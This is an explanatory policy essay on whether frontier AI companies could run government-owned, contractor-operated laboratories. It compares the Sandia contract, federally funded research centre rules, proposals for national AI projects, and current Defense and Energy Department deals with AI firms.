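# Could frontier AI companies run government-owned laboratories?

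## How a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor works

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a private company, university or nonprofit employs the staff and runs the laboratory under contract. The United States has used this arrangement since the Second World War, mainly for nuclear weapons and energy research, and some people now propose it for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One option is to have the laboratory run by a frontier AI company, a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains AI models at or near the best existing level. Such a firm has shareholders, cloud partners and products to sell. Whether it could keep all of these while running the laboratory is unclear and depends largely on what the government hires it to do.

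A laboratory's sponsor is the agency that owns it, pays for it and sets its mission, and its operator is the organisation that runs the whole laboratory for that agency. This division goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, when the University of California began running the Los Alamos laboratory at the government's request. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories work this way today. Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

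### The Sandia contract of 2017

Sandia National Laboratories, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, began by engineering the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons and now does a wider range of defence and energy research. Its sponsor is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons stockpile. National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a wholly owned subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell International, has operated the laboratories since 2017. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* sets out the terms between sponsor and operator, which are fairly typical of how the department deals with for-profit operators.

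The laboratory runs under a management and operating contract, the department's long-term agreement for having an operator run a whole government site while the government repays its costs. The operator must provide the people, materials and services, and do whatever else is needed to run the laboratory efficiently and safely. Most of the work is for the sponsor, but the laboratory also does projects for other customers. The government and the operator agree a separate price for any construction job above $10 million.

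Congress provides the money. Each year the agency's contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, enters an estimated cost based on the enacted budget, and the operator recovers its allowable costs up to the amount Congress has made available. The operator also earns a fee. At Sandia the fee has a fixed part, which the operator draws monthly, and an award part, which depends on a performance rating and which an agency official decides alone. Together they came to at most about $20 million in the first year. The parties set the fee schedule at the start for the whole contract. A change in the work does not reopen the schedule unless estimated costs move by more than 10%, and even then the officer must weigh other factors, such as how much more risk the operator now bears. An operator on these terms has little to lose if research proves expensive, and its fee does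 not grow if a discovery proves very valuable.

The contract began with a four-month transition, for which the operator recovered its costs but earned no fee. A five-year base term followed. The contract can then be extended through five one-year options, which only the agency can exercise, for a maximum of ten years and four months. The agency must consider the operator's performance when deciding whether to exercise an option, but good performance does not entitle the operator to an extension.

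The government owns the site and, under the department's standard property clause, the equipment that the operator buys for the laboratory at public expense. Ownership of what the laboratory produces is more complicated, and the Sandia contract has separate clauses for records, data, inventions and property. The department's usual data clause gives the government ownership of technical data and software that the laboratory's staff first produce under the contract. Sandia's patent clause, the version used when a for-profit operator has an advance waiver, lets the operator take title to an invention while the government keeps a free licence to use it. The operator owns the official files on purchases, and the government owns the financial records that are separate from those files.

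The operator, not the government, employs the staff. For AI this may be the arrangement's biggest advantage, because federal pay rules do not bind a private employer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes a new AI research centre under the Department of Commerce, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government pay, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor can offer such salaries, but the government need not reimburse them in full. At Sandia, reimbursement for the top managers' pay could not exceed the figures in Honeywell's bid during the first two years. The contract also discourages the parent company from lending its best people and then taking them back. If the operator moves a key manager within the first two years without approval,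 it forfeits two years of that person's reimbursable salary and bonuses.

Under the usual description, the sponsor decides what to do and the laboratory decides how. The Federation of American Scientists takes this description from an expert panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and gives as an example the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages for the space agency NASA. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, then gave the laboratory the task of building and operating Perseverance. Sandia's own history also credits the arrangement with insulating scientists from political pressure, so that they can speak as honest brokers. The contract terms are some reason to treat this laboratory's account of itself with caution. The agency alone decides whether to extend the operator's term and how much of the award fee to pay. It also has complete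 access to the site and staff, and can give any of the work to another contractor. An operator that wants its term extended therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

### What FFRDC status adds

Sandia is also a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. This is a legal status for a privately run body that does long-term research for an agency. It gives the body special access to the government but limits its other business. FFRDC status is separate from the management and operating contract, which governs how the government pays for a site and has it run. The two are easy to confuse because the sixteen contractor-run Energy Department laboratories have both, but either can exist without the other. Honeywell runs a weapon parts factory in Kansas City under a management and operating contract, and the factory is not an FFRDC. The Software Engineering Institute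 at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, is an FFRDC without such a contract.

The duties are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for nearly all federal purchasing, and currently exist in two versions. The codified text is *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2025 the council that maintains the rulebook began posting a rewritten version of each part, which agencies could adopt immediately as a deviation from the codified text. The Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025) is the rewritten rule on research contracts. Department of Defense contracting officers have had to use the new wording since 1 February 2026, under the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. Virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten texts, according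 to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council formally proposed a permanent Part 35 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, without giving a date for the final rule. The wording could still change. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the formal proposals have gone further than the interim texts.

Under both versions, an FFRDC gets access that an ordinary contractor does not: sensitive government data, the proprietary data of the government's suppliers, and government staff, facilities and equipment. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. These conditions would be harder for an AI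 company to meet than for most operators, because the suppliers whose confidential data it might see could include its competitors.

The new text is stricter on competition. Under it, FFRDCs "must not" use their privileged information or facilities to compete with private firms, whereas the older wording is only that this is "not the Government's intent". A separate provision bars an FFRDC from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. That bar does not apply to the parent company or its other subsidiaries in their own business. Honeywell can keep bidding for government work while its subsidiary runs Sandia, and on the face of the rule an AI company that ran a laboratory could keep selling its models to federal agencies. The laboratory must still be free of conflicts of interest, however, and a parent's sales are an obvious source of those.

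No general rule bars profit-making operators. An industrial firm may run an FFRDC, provided the centre is an autonomous organisation or an identifiably separate unit of its parent. An AI company's existing research division, whose staff work on both public and commercial models, would have trouble meeting that description.

To create an FFRDC, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively, publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, ensure that the government has enough expertise to judge the centre's work, and get approval from the agency's head. If the money comes from Defense Department appropriations, the law also requires a report to Congress and then a 60-day wait. The Commerce Department's last new centre, for cybersecurity, took about 17 months from first notice to contract in 2013 and 2014, which is a long time in AI. An FFRDC also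 may not do quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorises it, and it is unclear whether running a finished AI model for very large numbers of users would count as either. This limit could therefore matter more for AI than it has for physics.

### What a frontier AI company consists of

Frontier AI companies did not grow up around a government site, and they are organised differently. Their researchers and engineers often hold shares in the firm as well as earning a salary. The companies use very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent these from cloud firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind uses those of its parent company. Training on the chips produces model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the companies guard them closely. They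 sell the use of their models through products such as chatbots, coding tools and paid connections for other firms' software. Investors, including some of the cloud firms that rent out the chips, have provided much of the money and expect a return.

### An operator that can leave

The rules for federally funded research and development centres encourage long relationships, because continuity attracts good staff, but limit each agreement to five years. Before renewing, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether other sources could do the work and whether the centre has remained objective. The agreement must also settle in advance who owns the capital assets if the relationship ends, which implies that the laboratory can outlast any one operator. Closing the laboratory is a separate decision, which the sponsor takes when it no longer needs the work and no other agency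 will take it over.

Management of Sandia has changed hands twice. Lockheed Martin took over from the telephone company AT&T on 1 October 1993, according to Sandia National Laboratories' 1997 fact sheet, *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*. The operating company, Sandia Corporation, which was formed in 1949 solely to manage the laboratory, survived that change and passed from AT&T to Lockheed Martin. In 2017 a new Honeywell subsidiary replaced Sandia Corporation, and the contract required it to take on its predecessor's subcontracts, leases, permits and lawsuits. The laboratory kept its sites and its weapons work both times.

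The operator contributed more than administration. The government chose AT&T for its strength in both research and manufacturing, and Sandia was a deliberate copy of the company's Bell Laboratories. The later departures were possible because this know-how by then resided in a workforce and facilities that stayed when AT&T left.

An AI company could perhaps pass on its know-how in the same way, but the standard contract alone would not ensure this. Suppose the laboratory's research depends on weights that the company trained earlier and only licenses to the government, on chips that it rents under its own agreement with a cloud firm, and on researchers whose shares give them a reason to return to the parent company. The agency could still legally decline the next option year. If it did, it would keep the buildings and any data and software the staff had produced there, but it might not be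 able to run the models the work depended on.

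## What has been proposed, and what government would own in each version

Several people have proposed or predicted a much larger role for the US government in building advanced AI, but none of the main proposals quite describes a frontier AI company running a government-owned laboratory. Some would have the companies work for the government without settling who owns the results. Others would make the government an owner but don't include a private operator. Ownership of the model weights matters most, because it largely determines whether the agency could replace the operator.

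### A national project with the companies inside it

The best-known version is a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the online series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner expected officials to conclude that AI more capable than AGI would determine who wins wars, and that a start-up could not protect it from Chinese spies and should not control it alone. The leading companies would then merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

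Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture of cloud firms, AI companies and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The researchers would not necessarily work for the military. The comparison does not settle what the government would own. Boeing sells the government aircraft as a vendor, a company that sells a product or service it controls itself. Lockheed Martin is a vendor too, but it also ran Sandia for the government until 2017. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the companies would turn to civilian uses once the early danger had passed, much as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its bombers. An operator that sells chatbots while it runs the laboratory would have to do public and commercial work at the same time, which is harder.

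As of December 2026, no such project is publicly known, though the forecast period has two years left. The US government has become much more interested in the companies, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the talks reported in mid-2026 were about the government taking shares in them, not merging them.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The commission wanted multiyear contracts with AI companies for this purpose. Such a contract could pay for a government-owned laboratory, or just for the use of a company-owned model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a stricter version, a single project under direct government control, and recommends a board of technical experts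 with legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. This board would have much of the control over the work, but the government could set one up whether or not it owned the chips or employed the researchers.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies that could include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners would buy the next generation of chips together, build a large computing site in the United States and train a frontier model on it. The US government would consult the others but make the decisions itself. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allied governments share the costs, and concedes that the programme is notorious for running late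 and over budget. If a pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, giving private developers a strong reason to join.

A lead contractor at a jointly owned computing site is fairly close to an operator, but Belfield deals mainly with access to the weights and leaves open who would own them. The partnership could keep the weights in one place and let users connect to the model, or it could send copies to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Belfield also wants the companies to profit from the work, partly because buying them out could cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance.

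### The Energy Department's laboratories

Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, argues in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that a new Manhattan Project would fit AI badly, because private companies already hold most of the intellectual property and are making most of the investment. He thinks the Department of Energy's existing contractor system is still useful. It has nearly 80 years' experience protecting nuclear secrets, includes three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and has relied on industrial firms since DuPont and Union Carbide worked on the atomic bomb.

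This proposal is legally the closest to a company-run AI laboratory, but the AI companies would be the laboratory's clients rather than its operator. Poneman's example is Idaho National Laboratory, which helps several competing designers of nuclear reactors. It assigns them separate teams of scientists and keeps each firm's information confidential, so that every firm keeps its own intellectual property. If an AI company ran the laboratory, its rivals would have to trust a competitor's employees with their secrets, and few would be likely to agree.

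### Turning companies into public agencies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose public ownership, but only if the companies fail. They argue that the two firms may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and competitors a few months behind give similar ones away. Many people would still miss the products if the companies collapsed, so Schneier and Sanders want the government to take the companies over and split them in two. Public managers would run research and product development along the lines of the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would own the computing, like a water or electricity utility.

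Despite the comparison with national laboratories, the companies would become government agencies rather than contractors, with pay in line with the civil service. The closest match is the federally staffed National Energy Technology Laboratory. Removing private shareholders would end the conflict between their interests and public work, but the agencies would lose a contractor's freedom to set pay. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave. Neither company had failed by December 2026, so the plan's condition does not yet hold.

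### Shares without a laboratory

The proposal that got furthest with officials in 2026 was for the government to own part of the AI companies themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched it to President Trump in early 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By June 2026, senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI executives about firms voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as payments to households. Trump was also interested (Hale, 2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Altman proposed that the other leading companies give the same share (Moon, 2026).

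Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would give the public half of the largest AI companies, Common Dreams reported. The Washington Examiner quoted Sanders as saying the companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board. Firms with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law.

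If the government owned shares in an AI company, it would have a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but the company would still own its models and employ its staff. A 5% stake would not let the government direct the research. Even with half the votes, it could block decisions but would still have no laboratory of its own. A stake could also make the government a worse sponsor, because an agency that gains when a company's value rises has a reason to offer that company generous terms. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want the government to hold a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and difficulty making a profit.

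The table compares the proposals. "Open" means that the proposal does not settle the point.

| Proposal | Who owns the computing | Who owns the weights and code | Who employs the staff | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Open; perhaps a joint venture | Open | Open; not necessarily the government | National security officials, with the companies |
| The commission's AGI programme | Open | Open | Probably the companies under contract | Government sets the goal |
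| Belfield's allied partnership | The partners jointly | Open | Open; probably the companies for the most part | US government, after consulting the partners |
| Poneman's use of existing laboratories | Government, at the laboratories | Each company keeps its own | Contractors at the laboratories; companies for their own teams | The Energy Department for the laboratories; companies for their own projects |
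| Schneier and Sanders' public agencies | Local or regional public bodies | Government | Government | Public managers, with oversight by Congress |
| A 5% government stake | Companies and their cloud partners | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Senator Sanders's 50% stake | Companies and their cloud partners | Companies | Companies | Companies, with government votes and board seats |

### The case against government control

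Adam Thierer opposes all of these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from equity stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalization, to full government ownership, which he calls "hard". He argues that a market shows which ideas work because many firms try different things. Once the government is a part owner, he argues, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, so political judgement replaces that process. He also sees a danger to free speech, since AI is an information technology. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation to government ownership.

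Thierer's argument is strongest against a plan that merges the leading companies. A single government laboratory would leave other firms free to compete with it. But the government would still have to choose one company to operate the laboratory, and that company could gain public money, experience and influence that its rivals lack. Thierer's worry about officials picking winners applies to a company-run laboratory too.

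Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large public programme but object to secrecy and centralisation. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, as the link with weapons made them distrust nuclear energy. It could also start a race to build power stations and data centres, which China is very good at. They would prefer a public, civilian effort like the Apollo moon programme that would pay for safety research, energy, education and practical uses of AI. A company-run laboratory could follow either model, depending largely on how much of its work the agency classified.

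### How often the government has led before

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* offers some evidence on how likely a government project is and what form it might take. The researchers assembled 35 past US innovations, mostly from published lists, and sorted them into five classes that each resemble advanced AI in some way. They counted an innovation as government-led only if the government both decided whether to start or stop development and acquired the result. The share that met this test varied a great deal:

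| Class of innovation | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Very large projects, costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

The most common forms were consortia, in which the government coordinates several laboratories, and contracts with private firms. The figures show that government leadership is quite normal for expensive technology, but they are a weak guide to AI because the answer depends heavily on which class one puts AI in. The classes are also small, and a list of successfully developed technologies cannot show how often government-led projects fail.

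The researchers showed these data to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy during a three-hour online workshop. Participants gave estimates alone, saw each other's reasons, discussed them and revised their numbers. They assumed that someone in the United States would, by 2035, build an AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. On average, they put the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system at 34%, with a range of 11% to 61%. They considered a consortium the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave a government laboratory 4%, nationalization partway through a project 4%, and legal compulsion 3%.

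We can't learn much about private operators from the 4% figure, because the study counts Lawrence Livermore, which a contractor runs, as a government laboratory alongside the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy runs itself. Participants' main reason for the low number was that government laboratories are far behind the companies in talent and computing. A frontier AI company could bring the talent as operator, but the government would still have to find the computing. Several participants also thought the government would prefer a consortium because it would not want to pick a winner, which is a difficulty for any laboratory with a single operator.

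### An example laboratory

Suppose, as an illustration, that a federal agency owns a large computing site and every model that staff train there. It spends $10 billion a year on the laboratory and hires one frontier AI company to run it. The company employs the staff and keeps its shareholders, cloud partners and products. The agency sets the goals, as agencies do at other contractor-run laboratories.

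The laboratory's budget of $10 billion a year would exceed the Energy Department's whole science budget when Poneman wrote, which was about $8 billion. It would be far less than the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which Chessen and Martell put at the equivalent of about $100 billion a year today. That budget might not keep the laboratory at the frontier. Belfield projected in 2024 that a leading training run around 2028 would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and its computing site $10 billion to $100 billion. On those figures the agency could pay for the training run, but the site could take one to ten years of its budget. The agency would then be tempted to rent chips from the operator's cloud partner, and the government would no longer own the computing.

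## Telling an operator from a vendor

AI companies already do a lot of work for the US government, some of it on computers inside the national laboratories. Officials tend to call these deals partnerships, a word that could describe either a vendor or an operator. Five questions help to show which one a company is:

1. Who owns the model weights?
2. Who chooses the research programme?
3. Whose site and computers does the work use?
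4. Who bears the cost if the work fails?
5. Can the agency replace the company and keep the laboratory?

The five questions apply to a contract rather than a company, because one firm can be both an operator and a vendor, as Lockheed Martin was. The company running the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory would count as an operator on all five if its contract followed the Energy Department's usual terms.

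Whoever owns the weights can keep running the model, train it further and give it to another contractor. An agency that has just bought access can do these things only if its contract allows them. The Defense Department often needs to modify AI systems after it buys them, because new data can harm their performance and new threats can emerge. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department relies on its contractors to grant the intellectual property rights for this. But government ownership doesn't make a company an operator, because a vendor can sell something outright. For example, Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two supercomputers for Los Alamos with Nvidia technology, as the weapons agency NNSA (2026) announced in July, but it won't run the laboratory.

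The choice of research programme matters because a sponsor can have its laboratory work on problems that have no commercial market, while a customer can only pick from what a vendor offers and ask for changes.

Whoever controls the site and computers usually also controls who uses the model and when to turn it off. But this control doesn't show who owns the model, because a vendor can install its product on a customer's machines and still own it.

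An operator like Sandia's loses little money if a project produces nothing. A vendor normally pays to develop its product and recovers the money from sales. Because it takes the loss if the product fails, it will reasonably want to choose the research and own the result.

The question about replacement is probably the most useful of the five, because problems with the other four tend to affect its answer. An agency can replace a vendor by buying from a competitor, but it should still have a working laboratory, with its staff, computers and models, after it drops an operator.

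### The Defense Department's agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its digital and AI office, CDAO (2025). If the department spent the full amount on all four contracts over two years, it would pay $400 million a year, or 4% of the illustrative laboratory's budget. Google's contract went to Google Public Sector, which sells to government agencies, according to Kelly (2025), one of its vice presidents.

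Anthropic's contract was a two-year "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, as Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so its default clauses don't apply and each side has only the rights it negotiates. An official who wanted the government to own a model would have to write that into the agreement.

The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. They show a closer relationship between the Pentagon and AI companies than a simple software purchase. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon can brief the companies on military missions and its plans for adopting AI. The companies advise on its AI strategy, report on how their models perform, take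 part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future products. They act as trusted advisers, but The Intercept describes no transfer of model weights to the government.

The department decides what it wants to use the models for, but the companies decide what to train. In one of the released documents, the department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. Either way, the department had to negotiate for the model it wanted. If it had owned the weights and the laboratory, it could have assigned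 the training to the operator.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some of the terms. The military can use the models only through a cloud service. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the software that monitors and limits how people use the models, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances support the work. The Intercept found that a contract amendment allows the company's engineers to join military commands. An operator's employees would also work closely with officials, but these engineers are there to help the military use OpenAI's product.

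On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department's announcement, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" but few other terms. In July Warren (2026), a US senator, complained to the defence secretary that Congress had not received the details, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements. Outsiders therefore can't fully score them, but the announcement describes the companies as supplying technology, as vendors do.

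The Defense Department can replace a vendor fairly quickly. By September 2026, a little over six months after it broke with Anthropic over permitted uses, it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The military could keep its own data and networks, but it had no right to keep using the model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency had already lost access to an Anthropic model in June.

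### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The deal that looks most like a company-run laboratory is at Los Alamos. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with its cloud partner, Microsoft, to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, for work that includes research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

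Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia supplied the hardware for Venado, OpenAI supplies the o3 model, and Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the government. Triad is the operator, and the other three are vendors. If the agency replaced Triad, the next operator would take over the site and keep running Venado. If OpenAI withdrew, the laboratory would continue to operate, but it might have to stop using o3, depending on its licence.

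Running OpenAI's model on Venado still puts the government in a stronger position than using it through a company's cloud. Venado needs a copy of the model's weights to run it, so the laboratory has physical custody of something OpenAI guards closely. Custody would help in an emergency, but it doesn't give the government ownership. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has announced any transfer of rights that would let the government retrain the model freely or give it to a competitor.

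### The Genesis Mission and its consortium

The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It is building a platform to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). By October the programme had selected 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That month's announcements included $159 million for projects entering a second phase (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

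Companies take part by joining research teams. They were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and the national laboratories, and large teams had to include a private partner to apply for one $293 million round of funding. Companies also belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 so that companies could pool expertise with public researchers.

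In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. On paper, OpenAI is offering one department as much as it could earn from another under its 2025 defence contract, which is capped at $200 million.

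A computing credit lets researchers use a company's machines or models up to a certain value. Once they have spent it, the government has whatever they discovered but no computers or model weights. The pledges may also cost the companies well under $2.4 billion if the companies value the credits at the prices they charge customers. Free credits can also lead to sales, because scientists who build their work around one company's tools may later buy more. In the consortium, the companies are donors and suppliers. It is unclear who will own any new models the project teams train.

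### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 concerns how they supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

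Under the accord, the companies keep their models and choose their own research, and the government gets no laboratory, so the companies are neither vendors nor operators. The accord could still be of some use to an agency looking for an operator. Audits of a company's internal controls would be good evidence of whether it could run a secure site, if the agency could see the results.

The table scores each deal, with Sandia for comparison. "Probably" means that the published terms describe no transfer of ownership but don't rule one out.

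| Deal | Weights | Research programme | Site and computers | Cost of failure | Replace the company and keep the laboratory? | Company's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia contract, 2017 | Government owns software written there | Agency | Government | Government | Yes | Operator |
| Defence prototypes, 2025 | Probably companies | Department picks uses; companies pick what to train | Not public | Department for prototypes; companies for their main models | No laboratory to keep | Vendor |
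| OpenAI's classified deal, February 2026 | Probably OpenAI | Department picks uses; OpenAI picks what to train | Cloud service; OpenAI runs the safety software | Not public | No laboratory to keep | Vendor |
| Eight classified agreements, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Department's networks | Not public | No laboratory to keep | Vendor |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos, 2025 | Probably OpenAI | Laboratory for the science; OpenAI for the model | Government | Government for the science; OpenAI for the model | Yes, but perhaps without the model | Vendor |
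| Genesis consortium, 2026 | Companies for existing models; unclear for new ones | Energy Department and project teams | Both | Government for its awards; companies for their credits | Yes, but without the credits | Donor and vendor |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies | No laboratory to keep | Neither |

### Whether these deals lead to an operator role

Vendor contracts have arguably made it easier for an agency to hire an AI company as an operator than it was in 2024. An operator needs cleared staff, and OpenAI now has some. It also needs the agency's trust, which is hard to build without working together. Under the defence contracts, companies and officials exchange plans that neither would normally show an outsider. At Los Alamos, OpenAI and the laboratory have also had to get a commercial model running on a classified government machine.

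But a company can do all of this for years without coming any closer to running a laboratory. Placing engineers with a military command also does little to prepare it to manage a whole site, as Sandia's operator must.

Money is a bigger obstacle. If the defence department spent the full amount of a two-year, $200 million contract, an AI company with a 20% margin would earn about $20 million a year, matching Sandia's maximum first-year fee. The company could also sell the same model to other customers. An operator takes much less risk, but a company that expects its models to become very valuable has little reason to give up ownership of them in exchange.

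The Defense Department's buying strategy also suggests it does not want a single operator, since it aims to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026). In August, the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on its staff platform, GenAI.mil, according to the same article, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. A customer can switch between these products, whereas a laboratory's sponsor chooses one operator, usually for five years or more.

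OpenAI, at least, seems to want a different relationship with government. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal centre test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but developers would still decide what to release. In a government-owned laboratory, the sponsor would normally make that decision.

On balance, the current deals make an operator contract more practical but not much more likely. They give companies useful experience, but they also let them profit from government work while keeping their models. If a frontier AI company becomes an operator, it will probably be because an agency set out to create a laboratory and offered terms that could compete with ordinary sales.

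### The contract change that would mark the crossing

A vendor becomes an operator when it takes responsibility for running an entire government laboratory and the government owns what the laboratory produces. OpenAI could send a hundred more engineers to Los Alamos, put a newer model on a larger machine, or get a higher ceiling on its defence contract, and it would still be a vendor as long as it licensed the model and Triad ran the site.

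An operator's contract, unlike a vendor's, would give the government ownership of the weights, training code and training records first produced under the contract, and would require the company to give working copies to any successor. It is unclear whether weights count as technical data or software under the Energy Department's usual data clause, so the contract should name them. The government would also reimburse the company's costs and pay it a fee, instead of paying a price for access.

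Even with this clause, the agency could remain dependent on the company if the laboratory only fine-tuned the company's existing model, meaning that it trained the model a little further for particular tasks. The government might then own the adjustments but not the underlying model. Before signing, an official should ask whether a different company could legally and practically run the laboratory's main model the day after the first company left.

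## Deciding whether an existing AI company is needed at all

The surest way for an agency to avoid depending on an AI company's model is to choose another kind of operator, such as a university or nonprofit. That operator could recruit people individually from the national laboratories, universities and AI companies. Whether this would work depends mostly on how good the laboratory's models have to be.

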